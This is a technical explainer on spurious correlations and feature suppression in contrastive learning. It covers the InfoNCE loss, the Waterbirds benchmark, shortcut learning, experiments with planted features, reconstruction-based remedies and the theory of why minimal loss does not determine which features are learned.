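# Spurious correlations in contrastive learning

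## What contrastive learning is, and what makes a correlation spurious

Contrastive learning trains a neural network to turn inputs, such as images or sentences, into vectors of numbers, so that inputs that belong together get similar vectors and unrelated inputs get different ones. The training usually needs no labels, and one trained network can then be used for many later tasks, from sorting photographs to finding documents. Any faults in the network carry over to those tasks. If its vectors record the background of a photograph better than the animal in front of it, the network will do worse on every task that depends on the animal. This fault is easy to miss because animals and backgrounds tend to go together. Ducks mostly appear on water, for example, so a network that relies on this spurious correlation and has only learned to detect water will seem to recognize ducks until it is tested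 on a duck in a field.

### Encoders, views and pairs

The network that does the conversion is the encoder, and the vector it outputs is the representation of the input. Training an encoder on unlabelled photographs requires pairs that belong together, which are usually made by altering each photograph at random. For example, the training program might crop a photograph of a duck on a lake at random, perhaps shift its colours or blur it, and then repeat the process on the original with fresh random choices. Each change is an augmentation, and each altered copy is a view. The two views of the duck form a positive pair, and views of other photographs serve as negatives. The encoder has to place the two duck views close together and keep them apart from the negatives, without any label identifying the duck. The choice of augmentations matters a great deal because the encoder learns to ignore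 whatever they change at random.

After this first stage, called pretraining, a developer can either keep training the whole encoder with whatever labels are available, or freeze it and train a small classifier on its outputs. If the classifier is linear, researchers call it a linear probe and use its accuracy to judge what information they can extract from the representation.

### The InfoNCE loss

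The standard training loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced. It works like a multiple-choice question. The encoder sees one view (the anchor) and a list of candidates, exactly one of which is the positive, and the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy for picking the right one. For a single anchor:

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σᵢ exp(sᵢ⁻/τ) ) ]

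Here s⁺ is the similarity between the anchor and its positive, sᵢ⁻ is the similarity between the anchor and the i-th negative, and τ is a number called the temperature. Similarity usually means the cosine of the angle between two representations, which ranges from −1 to 1.

Suppose the positive has similarity 0.9, two negatives have similarities 0.1 and 0.5, and the temperature is 0.5. The exponentials are exp(1.8) ≈ 6.05 for the positive and exp(0.2) ≈ 1.22 and exp(1.0) ≈ 2.72 for the negatives. The positive's share of the total is 6.05/9.99, or about 0.61, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that share, about 0.50. An encoder that gave every input the same vector would make all three similarities equal, and its loss would be log 3 ≈ 1.10, no better than guessing. The negatives are needed to penalize such an encoder, because a constant vector would be a perfect solution if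 the loss only measured the distance between positives, as *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2019) points out.

The temperature controls how the loss distributes its push among the negatives. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, derive the gradient, which pushes each negative away in proportion to its exponential term. In the example above, the closer negative receives about 69% of the total push. At a temperature of 0.1, it would receive about 98%. A small temperature therefore concentrates training on the negatives that are hardest to tell from the positive.

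Van den Oord and colleagues showed that a perfect solver of the multiple-choice question would score each candidate in proportion to the probability of seeing it as the anchor's partner, divided by the probability of seeing it as a random draw. Suppose that one photograph in a hundred shows a reed bed, and that the reeds remain recognisable after cropping and recolouring. If the anchor shows reeds, its true partner is a hundred times more likely to show them than a random negative is, so detecting reeds rules out about 99 negatives in every 100. This lowers the loss just as recognising the bird would, and the formula does not distinguish between the two features.

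### Other ways of choosing pairs

The spectral contrastive loss is a close relative that is easier to analyse. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, define it as

−2E[f(x)ᵀf(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)ᵀf(x⁻))²]

where f(x) is the representation of a view, x⁺ is another view of the same item, x⁻ is an independently drawn view, and E is an average. The first term rewards a large inner product between positives. The second penalises any inner product between unrelated views, whether above or below zero, so it pushes them towards right angles, whereas InfoNCE goes on rewarding lower similarity all the way down. The attraction for theorists is a proof: minimising this loss amounts to spectral clustering, a classical method for splitting a graph into weakly connected parts. In this graph the points are views, and a line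 joins two views if a single original could have produced both.

Supervised contrastive learning uses class labels to choose its pairs. For each image, the other images in its class are positives and images from other classes are negatives. The loss averages an InfoNCE term over the positives. If the class is "waterbird", the loss pulls the representations of a duck on a lake and a gull on a beach together.

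In image–text training, the pairs come from the data itself. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and one for text. The positive for each image is its own caption, and the negatives are the other captions in the batch. The loss also compares each caption with the images in the same way. Developers commonly train text retrievers similarly, using a search query and a passage that answers it as the positive pair.

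Some methods don't use negatives. SimSiam passes two views of an image through the same network and pulls the outputs together. A constant output would satisfy that goal perfectly, but in practice SimSiam avoids it by blocking the gradient on one of the two branches. BYOL uses a slowly updated copy of the encoder for a similar purpose. Neither method is strictly contrastive, but both depend on augmentations in the same way as contrastive methods, and researchers often study them alongside SimCLR, which applies InfoNCE to two random views of each image. In *Views Can Be Deceiving*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran most of their experiments on spurious features with SimSiam because it works with small batches and datasets.

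Such encoders are widely used in 2026. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) describes pretraining followed by a light classifier or fine-tuning as the standard pipeline, and as most useful where labels are scarce. Image–text encoders classify images by written category names, run image search, and supply the visual input for many language models that accept images. Text retrievers find the passages that search engines display or language models use to answer questions. The people who build these products often did not help train the encoder and may know little about what information it keeps.

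### Core features, spurious features and groups

A core feature determines the answer in the later task. When the task is to name a bird, its shape and plumage are core features. A spurious feature, such as the water behind a duck, correlates with the answer in the training data but does not determine it.

The word "spurious" is a little unfortunate, because in statistics it describes a correlation that arises by coincidence or through a third variable, and ducks are not found on water by coincidence. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) notes that many of these correlations reflect natural relationships, like the one between grazing cows and grass. Machine-learning researchers mean something closer to "unreliable for this purpose". *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey of the field by Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), applies the term to non-essential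 features whose correlation with the label tends to change when the data change. An earlier version of the survey, by Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), has a formal definition in which the spurious attribute is "non-predictive" of the label. Read literally, that cannot be right, since the problem arises because the attribute often predicts the label very well in the training data. The more useful part of their definition is that the same attribute appears with more than one class, as water does when landbirds are also pictured on it.

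Waterbirds is the best-known benchmark for spurious correlations. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, most waterbirds have water behind them and most landbirds have land. A group is one combination of class and spurious feature, which here is the background, so two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. These images and those of landbirds on water are conflicting examples, in which the background points to the wrong class.

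The following invented results for 1,000 test images show why one has to look at the groups separately.

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Landbird on land | 730 | 723 | 99% |
| Waterbird on water | 220 | 209 | 95% |
| Landbird on water | 40 | 34 | 85% |
| Waterbird on land | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| All images | 1,000 | 970 | 97% |

The classifier in the table has an average accuracy of 97%, yet it gets most waterbirds on land wrong. A classifier that used only the background would still score 95% on these images, with 0% in two of the four groups. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, makes these failures visible. It is 40% for the classifier in the table and 0% for the background-only classifier.

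The real figures follow the same pattern. Sagawa and colleagues further trained a standard image network on the labelled Waterbirds images to minimise the average error. It classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, and reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test set, but its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0%. So the network had fitted the rare cases without learning a rule that carried over to new ones. According to the notes that accompany their code, *group DRO*, the average weights each group's test accuracy by the group's share of the skewed training set. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of that set, so a model that misclassified all of them in the test set would lose only about 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy.

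Worst-group accuracy is noisy when a group is small. In the table above, a single image changes the last group's accuracy by ten percentage points. The measure also requires someone to label the spurious feature in every test image, and it covers only the features that someone thought to label. *NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) argues that such group labels come from outside the model and may not match the bias the model acquired.

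Four other image benchmarks recur in the research on contrastive encoders:

- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. The task is to recognise blond hair, and gender is the spurious feature. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images.
- Coloured MNIST contains handwritten digits in two classes, and the colour of the digit goes with the class.
- MetaShift, in the version used here, asks for cats or dogs. Whether the scene is indoors or outdoors goes with the animal.
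- Spurious CIFAR-10 adds coloured lines to small photographs of ten kinds of object, and the colour of the lines goes with the kind.

All of these datasets are small compared with the collections developers usually use to pretrain encoders. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that the large collections have no annotations of spurious features, so nobody can compute worst-group accuracy on them. Waterbirds, coloured MNIST and Spurious CIFAR-10 are also artificial, since researchers added the spurious feature deliberately. They are good for controlled comparisons but much less useful for estimating how often an encoder in use goes wrong.

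### Correlation, shortcut and suppression

Researchers in this field use terms loosely. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists "shortcuts", "spurious correlations", "Clever Hans behaviour" and "confounders" as names for the same basic problem, mostly without precise definitions. (Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language.) *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also equates reliance on spurious correlations with the Clever Hans effect. Stricter terms are useful for contrastive learning because a problem can occur in the data, the learned rule or the content of the representation without occurring in the other two.

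A spurious correlation is a fact about data and a task. It is there before anyone trains anything.

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as learned decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. They named the problem "shortcut learning", grouping scattered findings about dataset bias, Clever Hans effects and other failures. In their toy example, a network learns to sort pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task, based on shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or position. All three also work on new pictures with the same layout, so testing on those pictures does not show which rule the network learned. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the stars and moons to other positions, the network's accuracy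 fell to chance, so it had learned position. They note that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the image. Whether a correlation in the data becomes a shortcut therefore depends partly on the network's architecture.

Feature suppression occurs when an encoder leaves a feature out of the representation, so that no later classifier can recover it. Robinson and colleagues define it by comparing distributions of representations. For example, holding an object's colour at red while everything else varies gives one distribution, and holding it at blue gives another. The encoder suppresses colour if the distributions are identical for every pair of colours, and distinguishes colour if they never overlap. Real encoders often fall between these two cases.

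The features in their mathematical set-up are statistically independent, so colour carries no information about shape and the data contain no spurious correlation. Suppression can still happen, because one feature may be enough to tell the positive from the negatives, and the loss then does not force the encoder to record another. Conversely, a shortcut can occur without suppression, when a representation encodes both the bird and the background but the classifier trained on top of it relies on the background. This calls for a different repair, since a better classifier could still use the information about the bird.

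### Why unlabelled data cannot mark a feature as spurious

Two teams might download the same encoder, trained on the Waterbirds images without their labels. The first team wants to identify the birds, so the background is a spurious feature that happens to correlate with the answer. The second team wants to map habitats and needs to know whether each photograph shows land or water. For this task the bird is the spurious feature, because inferring water from the presence of a duck fails on photographs of waterbirds on land.

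Both teams have the same encoder, trained on the same images. Any quantity computed from those images, such as how often two features occur together or how easily a network learns each one, is the same for both teams, so it can't be used to determine which feature is spurious. A training method that removed backgrounds would help the first team and ruin the second team's work. Geirhos and colleagues make this point about shortcuts in general, writing that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

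Labels help because they specify the task, mainly through examples in which features conflict. A photograph of a duck in a field with the label "waterbird" is evidence that a land background does not determine the label. Without the label, the photograph shows only that ducks can appear away from water, not whether the bird or the background matters. Labels do not help if every labelled duck is on water. The network with the stars and moons had the same problem. Without labels, it is also hard to define a spurious feature. Hamidieh and colleagues define it as a feature that correlates strongly with core features in most training examples but is not useful for downstream tasks. This definition is sensible, but an encoder cannot apply it during pretraining because it depends on the downstream tasks.

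Ideally, a general-purpose encoder would keep both the bird and the background, so each team could use the features it wanted. InfoNCE does not guarantee this, and experiments show that an easy feature can keep the encoder from learning a harder one. Even with a complete representation, the first team would still have the ordinary problem of training a classifier that does not rely on the water.

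Some features are spurious for almost any purpose. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and did fairly well by combining this with the hospital's rate of pneumonia. Few people would want an encoder to represent that token, except perhaps to check where scans came from. In such cases a developer can safely decide in advance to remove the feature, but the decision depends on knowledge of medicine and of how people will use the encoder, which the images don't contain. Methods that aim to remove spurious features without any labels have to rely on an assumption instead. A common one, which Hamidieh and colleagues adopt in their formal set-up, is that the spurious feature is easier to learn. This suits the Waterbirds dataset when the task is to name the bird, because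 water is easier to recognise than a species. It fails when the task is to identify the habitat, because the easier feature is then the relevant one.

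## How an easy shared feature crowds out the others

A feature helps an encoder solve the contrastive task if both views of an item share it and it differs between items. The reed bed in the earlier example meets both conditions. The same watermark on every photograph would not help, because it would not differ between items. Overall brightness would not help either if the augmentations changed it at random. A feature can meet both conditions without being useful for any later task, so the encoder can do well with features that nobody wants. Researchers ran into such features before contrastive learning became popular.

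### Shortcuts that researchers found by hand

Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, cut pairs of neighbouring patches out of photographs and trained a network to predict which of eight positions around the first patch the second had come from. This is a pretext task, an artificial task whose labels come from the data itself. They hoped the network would have to recognise objects and their parts to solve it. They expected that lines and textures running from one patch into the next could reveal the position, so they left a gap of about half a patch and shifted each patch by a few random pixels.

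The network still learned an easier solution, which relied on colour distortion from the camera lens. Lenses focus different colours slightly differently, and in some cameras the green channel shrinks towards the centre of the image relative to the others. The resulting colour fringes show where in the image a patch came from, and the network can work out the relative position of two patches from their absolute positions. Doersch and colleagues noticed the problem when patches with similar representations turned out to come from the same place in different photographs, regardless of what they showed. To check, they trained a network to predict absolute position. On the tenth of images where it did best, its error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Removing the green–magenta differences raised the error to 0.321.

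*Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles* (2016) describes similar problems with a network that puts shuffled tiles back in order. Adjacent tiles have similar brightness and contrast, edges continue across the border, and the colour fringes reveal tile positions here too. Researchers had to discover each shortcut before they could block it, which they did by normalising each tile separately, leaving gaps between tiles, and including greyscale images in the training.

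Doersch and colleagues had also considered training a network to detect when a patch came from a different photograph, but rejected the idea because colour statistics and lighting would make the task trivial. Contrastive learning on random crops is much the same task and has the same weakness. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020), which introduced SimCLR, showed that colour histograms alone are enough to tell crops of different photographs apart. None of the augmentations tested produced good representations on its own, even though the encoder could identify the positives almost perfectly. Combining cropping with random colour distortion made the training task harder and the representations much better.

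### Removing shortcuts automatically

In *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020) tried to remove shortcuts without needing a person to find each one. They define a shortcut by the pretext task alone, as an easily learned feature that predicts the pretext label and lets the network stop learning. This definition is broader than a rule that fails under other conditions, because it can include features that are useful later, such as a dog's eyes.

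One method puts a small network, the "lens", between the image and the encoder. The encoder learns to solve the pretext task, while the lens learns to alter images so that the encoder fails. A penalty on the squared pixel differences keeps the altered image close to the original. The method assumes that small changes can most easily destroy the features an encoder exploits first.

Minderer and colleagues rotated small photographs by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained an encoder to predict the rotation. They then added a small arrow to each image that showed the rotation. Without the arrow, a linear probe could name the object in 81.8% of test images. With it, accuracy fell to 17.8%. Accuracy recovered to 76.8% when they added a lens, a network trained to alter the images so that such shortcuts are removed.

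The gains were much smaller without planted shortcuts. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, the lens added between 1.8 and 3.7 percentage points for four pretext tasks. These figures come from joining the representations of each image with and without the lens, in case a later task needs what the lens removed. One of the four tasks resembles contrastive learning because it pulls altered copies of an image together and pushes other images away. For that task, the lens shifted the colour of the whole picture, which fits the finding about colour histograms.

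With SimCLR, the lens lowered linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet at every strength that Minderer and colleagues tried. It mostly blurred images and reduced their colour saturation. SimCLR's own augmentations do much the same, so they had probably dealt with these shortcuts already. But the lens also changed what the encoder learned, with benefits that ImageNet accuracy didn't reflect. On test pictures in which shape and texture conflict, the share of decisions based on shape rose from 29% to over 40%, and the average score on 19 other tasks rose from 48.8 to 51.5.

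### Three experiments with planted features

In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) studied competition between features more systematically. They built three datasets in which they could control the strength of the competing feature, then trained encoders on them with SimCLR.

In the first experiment, they laid a handwritten digit over each ImageNet photograph, repeated in nine fixed places, before applying the usual augmentations. They varied the number of different digit images. A digit shared by every photograph would not help tell the photographs apart, but the digits become more useful for this as more digit images are added. As the number grew, linear probes got better at identifying the digit and much worse at identifying the object in the photograph. Changing the batch size or the depth of the small network between the encoder and the loss made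 almost no difference. A network trained with ImageNet labels did about equally well however many digit images there were, so the digits were not simply hiding the objects.

Each image in the second dataset had two handwritten digits on a 112-by-112-pixel canvas. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80. After training, Chen, Luo and Li tested each size separately with a linear probe, showing one digit at a time. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the 20-pixel digit.

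| Width of the other digit in training | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | Supervised |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 99.1 |
| 40 | 98.3 | 96.2 | 99.2 |
| 50 | 87.5 | 96.5 | 99.2 |
| 60 | 24.9 | 88.5 | 99.1 |
| 70 | 19.8 | 74.5 | 99.1 |
| 80 | 20.3 | 39.9 | 99.0 |

An untrained network with random weights scores about 17% on the small digit, so at a temperature of 0.2 the encoder had learned almost nothing about it. The small digit was alone on the canvas during the test, so the large one could not have interfered with the classifier. In a separate test with digits of equal size, SimCLR did as well with eight on the canvas as with one, so having several objects in an image was not the problem either. A lower temperature delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

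In the third dataset, each image received a random number, written in binary as extra channels alongside red, green and blue. Each extra channel held one bit, repeated at every pixel. The augmentations did not change these channels, so both views of an image carried the same number. A few bits were enough to ruin the representation of handwritten digits, and the same happened with photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Other contrastive losses, larger batches and a stored queue of extra negatives did not prevent this.

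Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Unlearned*, ran a similar test in which each image combined a CIFAR-10 photograph and a handwritten digit in separate channels. With SimCLR, a linear probe classified the digit with 99% accuracy but the photograph with only 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. With MoCo-v2, a contrastive method that keeps a queue of negatives from earlier batches, the figures were 98% and 77%. The severity of the suppression therefore depends a good deal on the method and the data.

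### Why a few bits are enough

The arithmetic of InfoNCE helps explain how ten bits of shared information could displace everything in a photograph. Suppose that each anchor has one positive and 1,023 negatives. An encoder that can't distinguish the candidates gives all 1,024 the same score, so its loss is ln 1024 ≈ 6.93.

Adding ten random bits to each image gives 1,024 possible codes, so on average about one negative has the same code as the anchor. Suppose the encoder uses only the code and separates different codes perfectly, and the temperature is low enough that negatives with other codes contribute nothing to the loss. If K negatives share the anchor's code, the encoder can't distinguish them from the positive, and the loss is ln(K + 1). Averaged over the possible values of K, the loss is about 0.57. Using the random bits alone therefore removes 92% of the original loss, and learning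 the content of the photographs could reduce it by at most another 0.57.

The same calculation for other cases shows why larger batches help so slowly:

| Shared random bits | Loss left with 1,023 negatives | Loss left with 4,095 negatives |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 6.93 | 8.32 |
| 5 | 3.48 | 4.86 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 1.52 |
| 15 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Each additional bit halves the number of negatives that share the anchor's code, so the batch must double to restore that number. Keeping the remaining loss at 0.57 would require about a million candidates for twenty bits and over a billion for thirty. Chen, Luo and Li also point out that the necessary batch soon becomes larger than the dataset.

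The temperature also matters because, at 0.2, negatives still contribute to the loss even when their representations are at right angles to the anchor's. With 1,023 such negatives, an encoder that told every photograph apart would have a loss of about 2.07, while one that used only the ten bits would have about 2.18. Using the content of the photographs would then lower the loss by only 0.11, rather than 0.57. This is a rough calculation, but it fits the two-digit experiment, where the small digit survived longer at the lower temperature.

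This arithmetic shows how little an encoder can still gain once it uses the bits, but it doesn't explain why the encoder uses them first. It does so largely because they are so easy to learn. In principle, it could learn the photographs and ignore the bits, since InfoNCE allows either outcome. Robinson and colleagues show that minimising InfoNCE does not rule out suppression. Running out of useful negatives cannot be the whole explanation, because BYOL has no negatives and Chen, Luo and Li also saw suppression with it in a preliminary test.

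### What a correlation adds

The random bits correlate with nothing in the images, so collecting a more balanced set would not have prevented the suppression. A developer who removes every spurious correlation from the training data can still get an encoder that leaves out the feature they need.

A correlation between the easy feature and the core feature further reduces what the encoder can gain from learning the core feature. Suppose that in a set of photographs, half the birds are waterbirds, half the backgrounds are water, and the two are independent. With plenty of negatives, an encoder that already recognises the background could lower its loss by another ln 2 ≈ 0.69 by also learning to recognise the type of bird. If bird and background agree in 95% of the photographs, the gain is only about 0.20, because the encoder can already use the background to rule out most of the negatives that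 show the other type of bird.

A lost feature is also harder to detect when the feature that displaced it is correlated with the label. Random bits don't predict the label, so a linear probe's accuracy collapses when they displace an image's content. But if water displaces the duck, the probe can use the water to classify most test photographs correctly. The loss lowers accuracy only on photographs where the two conflict, such as a duck on land.

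### Making the encoder keep the content

One possible remedy is to train the encoder on a task that it cannot solve with a few bits, such as reproducing the image. Chen, Luo and Li also trained a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from it. The extra bits harmed it far less than they harmed a contrastive encoder of the same size. A random number doesn't help reconstruct a handwritten digit, so the code must also contain information about the digit.

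*Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020) combines the two approaches in a method called predictive contrastive learning. The encoder is trained with a contrastive loss, but its representation must also let a second network, the decoder, fill in rectangles blanked out of the image. If the representation omits the digit, the decoder gets the digit's pixels wrong and the loss goes up.

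Their clearest test used handwritten digits on photographs of unrelated objects. The table shows linear-probe accuracy on each, in per cent.

| Training method | Digit | Background object |
|---|---:|---:|
| Contrastive only (MoCo) | 15.7 | 48.5 |
| Filling in blanks only | 84.7 | 35.0 |
| Both | 88.3 | 46.5 |
| Supervised on both labels | 93.0 | 54.5 |

Most of the improvement on digits came from the fill-in-the-blank task, while the contrastive loss mainly helped with the background. When Li and colleagues used a jigsaw puzzle as the second task instead, digit accuracy stayed at 16.1%, presumably because the network could order the tiles using the background.

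The results on ordinary photographs were more modest. On a set of faces, the method was more accurate than the best purely contrastive method for gender (87.2% against 78.6%) and age (50.0% against 44.5%), but slightly less accurate for ethnicity (61.2% against 62.3%). On ImageNet with the full set of augmentations, it did no better than MoCo (71.0% against 71.1%). When cropping was the only augmentation, it reached 64.1%, against 59.0% for MoCo and 40.3% for SimCLR. The method seems most useful where nobody knows which augmentations to use, or where an augmentation that removed the dominant feature would ruin performance on another task.

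The method's decoder adds computation during training, although users can discard it afterwards. Without an initial period of filling in blanks only, digit accuracy was just 24.9%, apparently because the contrastive loss had already suppressed the digit and the encoder could not recover. Much of the method's benefit disappears if a developer has enough labels to fine-tune the whole encoder. After fine-tuning, the plain MoCo encoder reached 92.7% on the digits and the combined method reached 93.3%.

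Later researchers disagree about whether reconstruction is worth it. *DualContrast* (2024), a method for separating what an object is from how it is posed, needed a reconstruction loss to prevent suppression. Zhang and colleagues consider such a loss to require too much computation for training at the scale of CLIP. A more basic problem is that reconstruction favours whatever accounts for most of the variation in the pixels, which in many photographs of ducks would be the water. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses linear models to show that reconstruction is preferable when the irrelevant features are weak, and that matching the representations of two views is preferable when they are strong. So adding a reconstruction loss helps with features that are easy but take up little of the image, like the random bits, and may not help with a large and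 varied background.

### Have recent encoders had the same tests?

The experiments by Chen, Luo and Li and by Li and colleagues date from 2020 and 2021. They used convolutional networks, mostly small ones, and artificial images, and Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that many of their datasets are not fully realistic. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments on today's large encoders, which would require retraining one with a planted feature. Researchers have instead examined encoders that were already trained, which gives weaker evidence about the cause.

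The experiment closest to the two-digit one is in *CLIP Under the Microscope*, by Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025). They rendered scenes with one large object and three small ones, then looked for the single-object image whose representation was most similar to the scene's. Across seven CLIP-type encoders, that image showed the large object in 60% to 87% of cases. On real photographs the figure was 37% to 44%, where an encoder with no preference among the four objects would score 25%. Abbasi and colleagues attribute the preference to the transformer architecture, in which a large object occupies more of the patches that the network processes, and they report the same bias in transformers trained in other ways. These figures therefore can't be taken as a measure of the contrastive loss's effect.

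A small object can also have little influence on overall similarity and still be present in the representation. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) tested this by training linear probes to identify the attributes of particular objects from CLIP's image representations. Accuracy fell gradually from about 90% with two objects in the scene to about 60% with many, which is still well above chance and much milder than the collapse to 20% in the two-digit experiment. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) broke down CLIP's representations into a weighted list of concepts. When a dog moved from the centre of the image to the edge, "dog" dropped out of the highly weighted concepts. This also shows a change in emphasis, but does not establish that the information is gone.

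Some newer encoders include part of the proposed remedy. According to *Pretext Matters* (2026), DINOv2 and DINOv3 are trained both to match views and to predict hidden parts of the image, a task their developers added to strengthen local detail. This could well reduce suppression, but the jigsaw puzzle failed in Li and colleagues' experiments, which is a reason to test this rather than assume it.

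## Why a low contrastive loss does not fix which features are learned

Robinson and colleagues showed that, under idealised conditions, an encoder can omit a feature completely and still reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss. So when an encoder learns the digits but not the photographs behind them, training it longer to reach a lower loss would not necessarily make it learn the photographs.

### Suppressing and distinguishing a feature

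In this set-up, n features such as colour and shape determine each image. Each feature takes a random value independently of the others, and a function g turns each list of values z = (z¹, …, zⁿ) into a different image x = g(z). The encoder f turns the image into a vector of length 1, which is a point on a sphere.

To make the comparison of distributions from the first section exact, let μ(· | zʲ = a) be the distribution of the representations f(g(z)) when feature j is fixed at a and the other features vary.

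- The encoder suppresses feature j if μ(· | zʲ = a) = μ(· | zʲ = b) for every pair of values a and b.
- The encoder distinguishes feature j if, for every pair of different values, the two distributions never overlap (have disjoint supports).

Even if an encoder distinguishes red from blue, a linear probe may be unable to separate them, because their regions in the representation space could interleave too finely.

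### Two encoders with the same minimal loss

As the number of negatives grows, InfoNCE approaches the sum of two terms, apart from constants:

(1/2τ) E‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖² + E log E exp(f(x⁺)ᵀf(x⁻)/τ)

The first term is zero if both views of an image get the same representation. The second is lowest if the representations of all images spread evenly over the sphere.

Suppose each image in a dataset shows one arrow with a random direction and a random hue from the colour wheel, and an encoder maps each image to a point on a circle. One encoder outputs the arrow's direction and ignores its hue. It maps two views of an image to the same point, as long as the augmentations leave the direction recognisable, and its points cover the circle evenly because the directions do. Both terms of the loss are therefore at their minimum. The same argument applies to an encoder that outputs the hue and ignores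 the direction, so the two encoders have equal losses even though each suppresses the feature the other encodes.

The first proposition of Robinson and colleagues is the general version of this argument. For any feature j, there is an encoder that suppresses it and another that distinguishes it, and both attain the minimum. The proof needs several premises:

- The features are independent.
- Each one is uniform on a sphere of the same dimension as the encoder's output, so a single feature can fill the whole output space.
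- The features remain recoverable from every view.
- The encoder can be any function at all, however complicated.

### How far the premises hold

The exact tie disappears when features are discrete, as they often are in real images. If an encoder records only which of ten colours an object has, its representations occupy ten points and can't cover a sphere. Recording a second feature would lower the loss, but how much depends heavily on the temperature. The table gives the loss for images with ten equally common colours, textures and shapes. It assumes 1,022 negatives and an output with enough dimensions to space the recorded combinations evenly.

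| Features recorded | Loss at temperature 0.5 | Loss at temperature 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| Colour | 5.31 | 4.63 |
| Colour and texture | 4.98 | 2.38 |
| Colour, texture and shape | 4.94 | 0.61 |

At a temperature of 0.5, adding the third feature to an encoder that already records the other two lowers the loss by only 0.04. An encoder can therefore come very close to the minimum loss with two features, although reaching it requires all three. At a temperature of 0.1, adding the third feature lowers the loss by about 1.8.

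The definitions work poorly when features are correlated. An encoder that recorded only the background of the Waterbirds images would not count as suppressing the bird, because waterbirds mostly appear against water, so the encoder's outputs would be distributed differently for waterbirds and landbirds. Yet those outputs would not help identify a duck in a field as a waterbird.

The proposition also assumes that two views of an image share every feature. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) analyses pairs in which all the underlying factors vary, with nearby values more likely than distant ones but none ruled out. If the output sphere matches the space of factors, every minimiser then recovers the factors up to a rotation or reflection, so the loss can in principle determine the representation. But when the pairs keep some factors fixed, a distorted map can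 have a strictly lower loss than any faithful one. Ordinary augmentations such as cropping and recolouring do keep some factors fixed, such as the species of a bird.

Finally, the proposition does not account for difficulty, because it allows any function as an encoder. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this matters. Each input is a string of +1s and −1s, and the label depends only on the first few entries. The augmentation shrinks the remaining entries by a random factor but preserves their signs. An unrestricted encoder can use the signs to identify each input and then arrange the inputs without regard to the label.

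| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy on the label |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ideal | 4.939 | 100% |
| Spurious | 4.939 | 50% |
| Small neural network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Same, with a penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The first two encoders were constructed, and the other three were trained. Of the trained encoders, the linear one has the highest loss and the best accuracy, apparently because it is too simple to reach the bad solutions. *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) proves the related result that an encoder of limited capacity recovers the groupings that suit its architecture and ignores many others. Which low-loss solution training finds therefore depends on the network and the training algorithm as well as the loss.

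### Lower loss, worse shape

To test their theory, Robinson and colleagues needed images with several known, independent features. They used Trifeature, a dataset Hermann and Lampinen had built for *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) to study networks trained with labels. Each image shows one of ten shapes with one of ten textures and one of ten colours, at a random position and angle. There are 100 versions of each combination, or 100,000 images. Colour is by far the easiest feature, and a linear classifier could read it perfectly from the last convolutional layer of a network with random weights. Researchers still use the dataset, and *SynCo* (2026), for example, pairs its images to test encoders that take two inputs.

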